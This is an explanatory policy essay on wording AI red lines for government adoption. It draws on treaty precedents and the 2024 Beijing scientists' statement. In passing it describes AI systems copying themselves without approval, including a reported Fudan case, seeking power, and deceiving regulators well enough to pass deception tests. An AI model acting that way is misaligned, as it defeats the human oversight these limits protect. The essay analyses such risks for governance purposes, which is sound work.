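# Drafting AI red lines so governments can adopt them

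## What a government needs from a proposed limit

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that its proposers think nobody should ever cross. One common proposal would keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and another would stop AI systems from copying themselves without human approval. Scientists drafted a list of such limits in Beijing in 2024. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments have adopted few of the proposals.

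Binding limits on AI are hard to negotiate partly because the United States and China compete over the technology. The wording of a limit also matters to officials, because a diplomat has to get it approved at home and a regulator may one day have to prove that a company violated it. No study has separated the effect of wording from the effect of politics, so an outcome credited to a particular phrase may have had other causes.

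### Red line, threshold and prohibition

"Red line" has no fixed legal meaning. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site by supporters of the Global Call, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to permit. "Prohibitions" is a little too strong, since many red lines have no law behind them. It is safer to treat "red line" as a political term for a limit that its backers present as absolute.

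A threshold is a stated level of capability, risk or computing power at which a duty begins. A prohibition is a legal rule that forbids an act, either absolutely or unless someone meets certain conditions.

Take self-replication, where an AI system copies itself to other computers. Here is the same worry in all three forms:

- **Red line:** AI systems must never copy themselves without human approval.
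- **Threshold:** A developer whose model copies itself to an outside computer in more than 5% of standard tests shall notify the regulator within three days, and shall add safeguards before release.
- **Prohibition:** No developer shall release a model that can copy itself to a computer outside the developer's control, unless the regulator has licensed the release for research.

The figures are invented, but a real threshold would need figures of this kind. The threshold allows the dangerous ability and attaches duties to it, which a campaigner may well see as a retreat. The prohibition is closer in spirit to the red line, but the research licence means it is no longer absolute.

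### The parts of a limit

A workable limit has six parts, and the red line above leaves several of them blank.

| Part | Red line | Threshold | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee (whom the rule binds) | Nobody named | The developer | The developer |
| Forbidden act | Copying | Release without notice and safeguards | Release |
| Trigger | Any copy | Success in over 5% of tests | Ability to copy itself |
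| Exceptions | Human approval | None | Research licence |
| Who checks | Nobody named | The regulator | The regulator |
| Consequence | None stated | Extra duties; a penalty clause must follow | None stated; a penalty clause must follow |

Drafters most easily overlook who must comply with a limit. A rule that begins "AI systems must never" puts the duty on a machine, which a court cannot fine. Somebody has to decide whether the duty falls on the company that trains the system, the customer who uses it or the state where both operate. The choice also depends on the type of document. A treaty ordinarily binds states, so it reaches companies only if it contains a national implementation clause, which requires each state to prohibit people and firms under its jurisdiction from doing what the treaty forbids.

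A red line can restrict what people do with a system (a use limit), what the system is able to do (a capability limit), or the harm that results (an outcome limit). The OECD essay draws a similar distinction between uses and behaviours, with public surveillance as an example. A government could forbid the police to run AI surveillance in the street, or it could require developers to build systems that refuse to track people even when a user asks. Enforcing the first rule requires evidence about the police, while enforcing the second requires evidence about the model, which is often much harder to get.

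### Verbs, and the documents they sit in

Treaty lawyers attach great weight to a few verbs. "Shall" creates a duty, and "undertakes" creates one as a promise by the signing state. "Should" makes a recommendation. "Affirms", which often opens paragraphs in United Nations resolutions, records that the states hold a view but does not by itself require them to do anything.

Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions, terminology*, pairs treaty words with their non-binding counterparts: "shall" becomes "will", "obligations" become "commitments", and "parties" become "participants". The United States, in a submission to the International Law Commission (the UN body of lawyers that works on clarifying international law), also said that it reserves "shall" and "agree" for binding texts.

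One such verb put American support for the Paris climate agreement at risk on the last day of negotiations in December 2015. The final draft stated that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead with economy-wide emissions targets, while developing countries "should" continue their efforts. Just Security, a legal affairs site, attributed the "shall" to a last-minute typo. Secretary of State John Kerry told E&E News (*How the world solved the 'shall' crisis*) that the United States could not support the agreement unless the word changed. With "shall", the cuts would have been legally binding and the deal would have gone to a hostile Senate. With "should", as Balkinization (2015) explained, the cuts were a non-binding goal that the president could accept alone. The negotiators changed the word to "should". The verb mattered so much only because of the American constitution and the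 party that controlled the Senate.

The word "shall" does not guarantee a strong duty either. A treaty can provide that states shall "endeavour" to do something, or shall do it with due regard to their circumstances, which leaves very little to enforce. Lawyers therefore look at the whole document. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported that the Commission's drafting committee had settled on the participants' intention as the test of whether a text binds. A clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not intend to be bound, but other provisions can contradict it. The committee also pointed to a case between Somalia and Kenya in which the International Court of Justice did not treat the label "memorandum of understanding" as decisive. The Commission's members and governments disagree about what to call non-binding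 texts. The United States had urged the Commission to stop calling them "agreements", but the committee kept the word.

Five kinds of document matter for AI limits:

- **A treaty** binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying.
- **A UN resolution** varies in force. The General Assembly has no formal power to legislate, although its declarations can influence later law, while the Security Council can impose binding measures.
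- **A ministerial statement**, the text that ministers issue at the end of a meeting, carries political weight only.
- **A regulation** is domestic or European Union law, and it can bind companies directly.
- **A voluntary commitment** is a company's own promise, which the company can usually revise.

Lawyers call the non-binding texts among these soft law. Governments can adopt them quickly because they are not binding. In the United States, the president needs no approval from Congress to enter into a non-binding instrument with another government, according to the US submission.

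### Obligation, precision and delegation

Sorting documents into binding and non-binding is too crude for comparing limits, because a non-binding text can set a more exact limit than a binding one. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposes three separate scales. Obligation is how legally binding a rule is. Precision is how unambiguously the rule states what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given somebody else, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule.

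Each scale runs by degrees, though for convenience the article also sorts instruments into high and low:

| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization agreements |
| High | Low | High | Early European competition rules |
| High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 |
| High | Low | Low | Vienna ozone convention, 1985 |
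| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 |
| Low | Low | Low | Group of Seven |

The red line on self-replication belongs in the bottom row. It would rank high on obligation and delegation, and its precision would depend on how the regulator tests whether a model "can" copy itself.

The scales interact, which makes precision more valuable in a treaty than in a statute. Domestic law can use vague standards such as "due care" because courts exist to fill them in. Between states there is often no such court, so the governments that a vague rule binds interpret it for themselves. But a precise rule is not necessarily a strict one. Abbott and colleagues point out that if drivers normally do 50 miles per hour, a sign telling them to drive slowly may slow them down more than a precise limit of 55. They add that vague treaty language is generally deliberate rather than a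 failure of drafting.

### Do stricter texts win fewer parties?

Drafters may choose vague wording to attract more states. A state that joins a strict treaty has to change its behaviour or risk being accused of breach, so the stricter the treaty, the fewer states will join. If that is right, the drafters of an AI limit have to choose between a strong text with few parties and a weak one with many. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) emphasises that states often prefer softer forms of law, with less precision and weaker obligations.

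Evidence from environmental treaties only partly supports the idea that stricter terms discourage governments from joining. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma* (Bernauer and colleagues, 2013) coded 211 global environmental treaties and protocols for features such as numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and counted how many states had ratified each by 2006. After adjustment for age, subject and other features, treaties with specific targets had about 30% fewer ratifications. Monitoring and enforcement provisions showed no significant effect. Treaties with a procedure for settling disputes had about 29% more ratifications, and those that promised assistance to developing countries had roughly seven times as many as those that didn't.

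So a government may be reluctant to accept an exact target but still agree to inspections. The evidence for this is limited, though. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a provision existed, and they acknowledge that many of the enforcement provisions may have been nominal. Drafters also choose their wording partly according to who is likely to join, so cause and effect are hard to separate. And a great power gives up less by joining a wetlands treaty than by accepting a limit on a technology with military uses.

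Gilligan (2004) argued on theoretical grounds that the trade-off disappears when a treaty lets states set their policies at different levels, because a reluctant state can then join without weakening the others' commitments. A later paper on world trade, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, notes that the few studies comparing treaties at their creation find little support for the trade-off, which fits his argument. Some AI limits allow this flexibility, since states could adopt different thresholds or phase in the same one at different speeds. A red line in the strict sense doesn't, because it prohibits the same thing outright for every state. Its drafters would have to win over reluctant states by other means, such as technical assistance.

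### What diplomats and regulators have to work with

Diplomats negotiate under instructions from their capitals. Before a delegation accepts a sentence, the foreign ministry has usually consulted other parts of the government, which for AI may include the defence and industry ministries. Each new phrase raises more questions, such as whether it covers the country's military, whether it binds the country's companies and whether government lawyers have reviewed it. Negotiators therefore like agreed language, meaning phrases that states have already accepted in an earlier text. For example, the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and according to Abbott and colleagues, most later arms control agreements repeat that clause word for word.

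New wording also carries a risk for the other governments in the negotiation. When the Americans asked for "should" in Paris, the French hosts reportedly warned that further changes could bring down the deal, because India and others also wanted late changes.

The same instinct favours attaching AI limits to existing treaties. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Several wanted to use the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties as the basis for limits on AI help with weapons of mass destruction, instead of negotiating new and possibly weaker treaties. This would spare diplomats an argument over whether such weapons are unacceptable, but it would leave open what a developer has to do to keep a model from helping with them, since the existing treaties predate the technology.

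A regulator's difficulty comes later and is mostly in proving a violation. To enforce the prohibition on self-replication, an agency would have to show that the company developed and released the model, that the model could copy itself to a computer outside the company's control, and that no licence covered the release. An investigator can gather evidence on each of these. A ban on AI systems "unduly increasing" their power and influence, which the OECD essay uses to illustrate the problem, is harder to apply. It is unclear whether it would cover a persuasive answer, or a request for more computing power to finish a user's task. The essay suggests a tighter version that covers actions that leave the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. That is an improvement, but an AI agent that installs a useful program might meet this definition too.

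Operational wording lets someone other than the bound party tell whether the limit has been crossed. Aspirational wording states a value or goal with no test, deadline or named duty-holder. The experts in London repeatedly had trouble making limits operational. They could not easily say what makes manipulation "material", or how to prove that a system caused a particular psychological harm. They expected any cut-off for self-improvement to look arbitrary, because AI already helps to build better AI. Many warned that red lines risk becoming "purely symbolic" without technical means of verification. But several also warned that companies could use the demand for measurable evidence to delay action indefinitely, which is a reasonable concern for slow or scattered harms.

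Regulators would have an easier task if developers bore the burden of proof. The OECD essay proposes that developers show before deployment that their systems will stay within the limit, much as nuclear plant operators must. It acknowledges that the developers of many current language models probably could not do this. The rule could effectively ban models already in use, depending on how much proof a government demands.

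### Why "red line" can sound like a threat

Diplomats knew the phrase "red line" long before AI campaigners took it up, and they associate it with ultimatums. On 20 August 2012, a reporter asked President Barack Obama whether he might use the military to keep Syria's chemical weapons safe. Obama (2012), in *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Following a Press Briefing*, replied that he had not ordered military engagement, but that a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said crossing it would change his "calculus" and bring "enormous consequences".

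Obama's red line on Syria was loosely drafted. It was addressed to the Syrian government and "other players on the ground". The trigger was "a whole bunch" of weapons, with no quantity given, and the consequence was unspecified, so listeners supplied their own. For example, Klapper (2012), in *Obama calls WMD his 'red line' in Syria*, reported for the Associated Press that the president had outlined the point at which he could feel forced to intervene militarily.

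A year later, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the administration announced that Obama had decided on limited military action. By then, according to PolitiFact (2013), he had begun describing his red line as the international community's. The strikes never took place, and Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical stockpile. People still argue over whether the episode damaged American credibility or showed that the threat had worked.

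Negotiators also use the phrase for a point on which a delegation will not give in. The journalist Ed King, writing from Paris in 2015, called binding emissions cuts "a US red line". A delegation uses this kind of red line to keep words out of a text, which is nearly the opposite of what AI campaigners intend, since they want states to accept a common limit. A foreign ministry may instead hear one country threatening another or announcing what it will refuse to discuss. "Threshold" and "prohibition" carry much less of this history, but they are less catchy. It is hard to establish whether the connotation has reduced support for AI proposals, because a government that objects to the phrase may also object to the limit.

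### What counts as uptake

Governments can take up a proposed limit at four levels. At the first, ministers or officials repeat it in speeches. At the second, governments include it in an official text, such as a resolution or ministerial statement. At the third, it becomes a binding rule, in a treaty in force or in domestic law. At the fourth, an authority enforces it, for instance by fining a company or ordering it to withdraw a product.

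The last two should be kept separate. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that one could still ask whether legal form improves compliance. A ban may have no recorded cases because everybody obeys it or because nobody checks. The content also matters at every level. A minister who praises "red lines" in general, without naming an act that AI must not perform, has not yet endorsed a limit.

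Governments need not move through these levels in order, and the process may take a long time. States adopted the loosely worded ozone convention in 1985 and the precise Montreal Protocol only two years later. They adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 but took until 1966 to adopt a binding covenant on civil and political rights.

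## How earlier treaties worded bans on dangerous technology

Supporters of AI red lines often argue from precedent. The website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, along with a UN declaration on human cloning, as evidence that rival governments can agree to stop a dangerous technology. Human Rights Watch has likewise cited a 1995 protocol on blinding lasers to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons. The four texts differ greatly in their wording and in what governments did with them.

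### Biological weapons: an absolute ban with a test of purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Under Article I, each state undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also covers weapons and equipment designed to use these agents or toxins in war.

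The words "no justification" set a purpose test, which makes the ban workable by tying it to what the material is for. Vaccine laboratories need live anthrax, so a flat ban on anthrax would have stopped medical research. A list of forbidden microbes would have gone out of date as scientists discovered or engineered new ones. Under the purpose test, a vaccine laboratory can keep a few grams of anthrax but not several tonnes dried for spraying, because no vaccine programme needs that.

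The Biological Weapons Convention's drafters could write "never" because they had put the exceptions into the definition of what they were banning. Someone drafting an AI red line could do the same. A state can still leave the convention on three months' notice under Article XIII, which repeats the withdrawal clause of the 1963 test ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed this convention and several other arms and environmental treaties and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole agreement. For a cap on the computing power used to train AI, Finke recommends a similar withdrawal clause with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

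Governments accepted the biological weapons treaty partly because it left out chemical weapons. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, which reprints the treaty with a history of the talks, describes a long argument over whether to ban biological and chemical weapons together. Britain proposed a biological ban alone in 1969. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both and warned that separating them might speed up the chemical arms race. The United States sided with Britain. Armies had fought with chemical weapons and kept stocks to deter attack, so many states would not give them up without assurance that others had done so.

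Moscow changed its position in March 1971, and that December the General Assembly commended the convention by 110 votes to 0. To address the worry about chemical weapons, Article VIII preserves the 1925 ban on using poison gas, and Article IX commits the parties to keep negotiating a chemical treaty. This wording made a narrow ban easier to accept, but the United States also had little to give up, because President Nixon had already renounced biological warfare in 1969. The UN disarmament office's page *About the Biological Weapons Convention* lists 187 states parties.

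Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention use. The parties later declared at a review conference that using biological weapons would still violate the convention, because nobody can use a weapon without possessing it. The lack of inspectors was a more serious gap. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. France abstained in the 1971 vote partly because it thought the controls inadequate, though it passed its own law against biological weapons the following June. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after ratifying, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A ban that depends on purpose is especially hard to enforce without inspections, because a fermentation tank looks much the same whether it is making vaccine or a weapon.

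Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. This national implementation clause is probably the most useful part of the convention for AI, since private companies build most of the leading models. Any treaty like those advocates have drafted against superintelligence would depend on such a clause. Article IV sets no deadline and requires no criminal penalties. The United States ratified the convention in 1975 but did not make the banned activities a federal crime until 1990. An AI version would also have to settle which government acts when a company trains a model in one country, runs it on servers in another and sells access in a third.

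The purpose test works poorly for general-purpose AI models. A treaty that banned models "of types and with capabilities that have no justification for peaceful purposes" would allow almost all of them, because a model that could help a terrorist grow a pathogen also helps students with biology and companies with vaccines. The quantity of a microbe often indicates what it is for, but a single copy of a model can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. The test would still cover a system trained specially to design weapons. For general-purpose models, drafters would need another rule, such as a limit on what the model can do or a duty to install safeguards.

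Article II of the Biological Weapons Convention gave states nine months to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful uses. A laboratory can incinerate anthrax in front of witnesses, though it may have hidden some. A similar rule for AI models would be harder to verify because models can be copied. A developer that deletes a model cannot prove that nobody kept a copy, and one remaining copy is enough to make any number more.

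The Global Call's examples of possible red lines include a ban on deploying AI systems that "violate the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions". These conventions bind states, so an AI system cannot violate them.

### Chemical weapons: the same test with lists and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993, and it entered into force in 1997. Under Article I, states undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons, and this time the ban expressly includes using them. Article II defines the weapons broadly, covering toxic chemicals and their ingredients "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". That exception applies only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes.

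The negotiators then added what the biological treaty lacks, a list of chemicals to watch and an organisation to watch them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, receives declarations from states and sends inspectors to factories. Its work follows three lists, called schedules:

| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
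| 1 | Few or no uses except as a weapon | Sarin | At most one tonne per state, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | For most, plants declare amounts above one tonne a year |
| 3 | Large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | Plants declare output above 30 tonnes a year |

In the terms of the previous section, the schedules are thresholds inside a prohibition. They determine who must report and where inspectors go, but an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if somebody intends to poison people with it. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Novichok agents were not on the schedules, but the purpose test already covered them. In November 2019 the parties voted to add them, the first time they had added chemicals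 to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020.

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention needs ratification, which can take years. Changes to its schedules, the lists of controlled chemicals, can be made faster. If the OPCW's executive council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, it binds all parties. If a party objects, the full membership decides. An AI treaty could likewise put the prohibition in the main text and the test scores or computing limits in an annex, so that diplomats wouldn't have to agree on lasting figures for a technology that changes every few months. The procedure would need to be faster, though, since the new rule on Novichok agents took effect more than two years after the Salisbury attack. Governments may also hesitate to let technical experts set figures that determine which of their companies can release a product.

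A schedule of dangerous capabilities would also be harder to write than a schedule of chemicals. Sarin has the same toxicity wherever it is tested, and a chemist can identify it from a sample. A model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and whether anyone trains it further after release, so two competent testers may get different results from the same model.

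A developer that trains a larger general-purpose model may also discover afterwards that it has a dangerous capability nobody planned, whereas expanding a plastics factory doesn't cause it to make sarin. A definition based on the developer's intent would miss unplanned capabilities. The treaty would have to require tests at fixed points, such as during training and before release, and state what the developer must do if the model fails.

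According to the Global Call, the OPCW has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That figure excludes any undeclared weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under the deal that followed Obama's red line, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Chemical inspectors at least have tanks, pipes and deliveries to examine. AI inspectors could look for the very large data centres used to train frontier models, but a finished model fits on a few hard drives, and someone can move it without leaving much trace.

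A treaty's exemptions need to be worded as carefully as its ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 100 of the hostages died. States argued for years about whether the exemption covered such chemicals, and the parties did not decide against spraying them for law enforcement until 2021. A ban on AI mass surveillance that exempts policing could lead to a similar dispute, since the police are likely to be the main users of such surveillance.

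### Blinding lasers: a ban that one army had already accepted

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could blind soldiers. The United States at first opposed a ban. According to Human Rights Watch, US military lawyers had concluded that blinding people intentionally was legal under existing law. Armies also use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some of these can damage an eye by accident. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reported that in January 1995 the American delegate Michael Matheson argued that the difficulties for such legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

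On 13 October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted a ban on blinding laser weapons as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). The protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness", whether that is their only combat function or "one of their combat functions". It protects only "unenhanced vision". It also prohibits states from transferring such weapons to anyone.

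Each phrase narrows or protects the ban:

- **"Specifically designed"** leaves out a rangefinder that blinds somebody by accident.
- **"One of their combat functions"** stops a manufacturer from escaping the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second use.
- **"Unenhanced vision"** means the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. A laser meant to damage gunsights is outside the ban even if it blinds the soldier looking through one.
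- **"Permanent blindness"** has a medical definition, vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes with no prospect of recovery.

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons does not forbid states from developing, making or stockpiling these weapons. It also does not cover "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. When they use other military lasers, states must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people permanently, including training their troops.

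On 1 September 1995, before the conference, the Pentagon announced a policy against lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind unenhanced vision. Human Rights Watch warned at the time that this wording might miss many blinding lasers. American officials already had approval for nearly the same wording when it appeared in the treaty six weeks later. The Pentagon had changed its policy before then, after a campaign by Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, so the treaty's wording did not persuade it to change. The wording did let the Pentagon join the ban and keep the lasers it cared about.

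The ban on blinding laser weapons took effect on 30 July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it was the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before anyone deployed it in battle (statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998). Human Rights Watch reported in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding laser programmes since 1995, although the Senate had not yet ratified the protocol. But Human Rights Watch also suspected that some of the same weapons were coming back as dazzlers. The cancellations and the return of some weapons as dazzlers are both plausible effects of a narrow ban.

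Drafters of an AI ban could reuse the phrase "as one of their functions", because AI systems usually have many. They could also copy the two levels of duty, banning systems built for a forbidden purpose outright and requiring precautions for everything else. Reusing "specifically designed" would be riskier. Engineers who build a blinding laser choose its power and wavelength for that purpose, and their design papers are evidence of it. But a general-purpose model can be good at helping with cyberattacks even if nobody intended it, so its developer could truthfully deny designing it for that purpose. Replacing "designed to" with "able, in a stated test, to" would cover abilities nobody planned, but it would remove the design requirement that made the laser ban tolerable to its strongest opponent.

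### Human cloning: a treaty lost over what it did not mention

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, which means making a cloned embryo and carrying it to birth. They wanted to deal later with research cloning, in which scientists take stem cells from a cloned embryo. Both countries had already banned research cloning at home, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*. They proposed the narrower ban because they thought everybody could agree to it.

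The United States, Spain and others refused to leave research cloning out of the ban. Langlois (2017) explains in *The global governance of human cloning* that some states feared banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly approve research cloning, while states that wanted the research could not accept a ban on both. Even Germany's parliament told its delegation in 2003 to change course, because members disliked a treaty that seemed to condone research cloning. That November the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the debate.

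A year later diplomats gave up on a treaty and tried to write a declaration instead. The Belgian diplomat Marc Pecsteen told reporters that the idea was to find "some general language that we could all live with" (Times Higher Education, *UN treaty on human cloning proves unattainable*, 2004). The resulting *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (UN General Assembly, 2005) asks states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life.

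The UN Declaration on Human Cloning calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity. The phrase can mean "because", which would call for a ban on all human cloning, or "to the extent that", which would call for a ban on only the kinds incompatible with dignity. *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), a United Nations press summary of the committee's final meeting, records delegates using both readings. The United States voted for the text as a call to prohibit all human cloning. Russia also voted for it, hoping that states would allow research cloning where it did not harm human dignity. Britain, China and Japan voted against it because it could be read as a total ban.

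At the same meeting, Belgium proposed a plainer paragraph that called on states to prohibit reproductive cloning, and separately to prohibit other forms of cloning inasmuch as they were incompatible with human dignity. The amendment lost by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions, although delegates on both sides had condemned reproductive cloning. The declaration names reproductive cloning only in its preamble, in words taken from a 1997 UNESCO declaration. That wording also went to a vote and passed by 59 to 47.

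Sources disagree about the final count on 8 March 2005. The UN's own history, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings*, gives the official figure of 84 in favour, with 34 against and 37 abstentions. The Center for Genetics and Society gives 87 in favour. C-Fam's *General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human Cloning*, which welcomed the result, reaches 90 by adding countries that missed the vote. Seven delegations later told the UN that they had meant to vote yes, but adding them to the official figure gives 91, less than half of the 191 members at the time.

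The Global Call nevertheless lists the declaration among its successes, saying it "established a crucial global norm" against the harms of reproductive cloning. The norm is widely shared. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, and almost every delegate who explained a vote in 2005 opposed it. But UNESCO's members had agreed on the norm eight years earlier and had stated it more clearly than the declaration did. Britain and Japan announced that their policies on research cloning would not change, and Belgium said it did not feel bound. The absence of any confirmed human clone is also weak evidence that the declaration worked, because most people on both sides of the debate think cloning a person would be unsafe.

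UNESCO's later work also counts against the campaign's reading. A UNESCO working group considered a binding convention from 2008 to 2011, partly because it found the existing rules inadequate, but gave up when states could not agree. Langlois reports more support for a ban by 2015 but no practical progress. The declaration put a disputed sentence into an official text but had no further uptake.

Drafters who ban only the worst AI practice should expect objections about similar practices the ban leaves out. Some governments might read a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval as permission to build systems that copy themselves with approval. The biological weapons treaty dealt with a similar fear through its two clauses on chemical weapons, and an AI text could likewise state that leaving a practice out does not mean approving it. This would reassure a government worried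 about implied permission, but it would do little for one that wants the related practice banned too, as the United States did on cloning.

The comparison is imperfect because the cloning dispute was about the moral status of embryos, and most proposed AI limits raise no similar question. But they do contain phrases as vague as "human dignity". Two of the Global Call's examples depend on "meaningful human control", which one government could take to mean that a person approves every action and another that a person can switch the system off.

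## The limits scientists drafted in Beijing in 2024

In March 2024 AI scientists and governance experts agreed on five red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing. It was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring Chinese and Western researchers together. Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The Turing Award is computing's highest honour. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' press release, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

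### Five limits on machines

All five lines have the same subject, "no AI system", followed by "should". The table completes the sentence.

| Red line | No AI system should... | Kind of limit | Words without a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Capability | "similar or greater abilities", which describes the new systems that count as copies |
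| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Act | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially" help "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, or "violate" the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | Act, judged by its effect | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Capability, defined by the harm | "serious", "equivalent" |
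| Deception | be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Capability | "consistently" |

None of the red lines has a state, company or user as its subject, so no one is in breach when a model crosses one. The organisers came closer in their summary for the press, where FAR.AI's release describes the scientists as advocating "prohibiting the development of AI systems that can" replicate, seek power or deceive. Development is something companies do, so this wording is closer to a law. It also changes what is prohibited, because the statement's power-seeking line would let a developer build a system that could seek power, provided it never did, while the press release's wording would ban building it.

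A capability limit lets a regulator step in before anyone gets hurt, but it also applies to models that have an ability and never use it. The replication line has a further problem because it makes a model's ability depend on approval, which a person gives on a particular occasion. A developer could comply only by building a lock that prevents copying until someone approves. The line doesn't specify who must approve, and if any user can, the lock offers little protection. Read strictly, the words "and assistance" also mean that approval is not enough if the model then makes the copy alone.

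Researchers at Fudan University later announced that an AI system had crossed a "red line" by copying itself without human help (Cuthbertson, 2025, *AI crosses 'red line' after learning to replicate itself*). If the researchers had told the system to copy itself, its developer could argue that the researchers had approved the copying. The Beijing signatories had not appointed anyone to settle such a dispute.

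The word "substantially" in the weapons line needs a baseline, because a model may add a great deal to a novice's knowledge but nothing to a virologist's. The clause on the weapons conventions can be read in two ways. If it forbids AI systems from violating the conventions themselves, it has the same flaw as the Global Call's version, since the conventions bind states. If it forbids AI systems from helping "actors" violate them, it makes sense when the actors are governments but not when they are terrorists, who are not parties to the conventions.

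The cyberattack line does not specify how large a loss must be or whose losses count. A loss that would ruin a small shop would be trivial for a bank. "Equivalent harm" is worse, because somebody would have to decide how many cancelled hospital operations equal a given amount of money. The World Economic Forum (2025), in an article that refers to the Beijing statement, lists "breaking into computer systems" as a possible red line. That rule could be enforced without counting losses, but it would need an exception for companies that hire hackers to test their own defences.

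The red line on deception does not require proof that a model meant to deceive, which a regulator would find nearly impossible to establish. But a model that deceives well enough will pass the tests designed to detect deception.

One of the signatories, Yi Zeng, soon proposed four red lines with Guan and other colleagues. Their paper, *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, calls the Beijing lines an initial step but "somewhat ad hoc". The new lines add mass surveillance and manipulation but are no easier to enforce. One would stop AI from independently researching technologies that do not benefit humanity, and the paper notes what still needs refining in each line.

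### The passage a regulator could use

After listing the red lines, the scientists asked governments to start "domestic registration for AI models and training runs" above "certain compute or capability thresholds". Compute is the computing power used to train a model. This passage states or clearly implies most parts of a workable limit. The developer registers, the government keeps the register, and the regulator gets "levers to stem distribution and operation" of dangerous models. The passage mainly lacks a number for the threshold. A legislature can choose one for compute, and a company knows before training begins roughly how much compute it will use. A capability threshold would take more work because somebody has to design the test.

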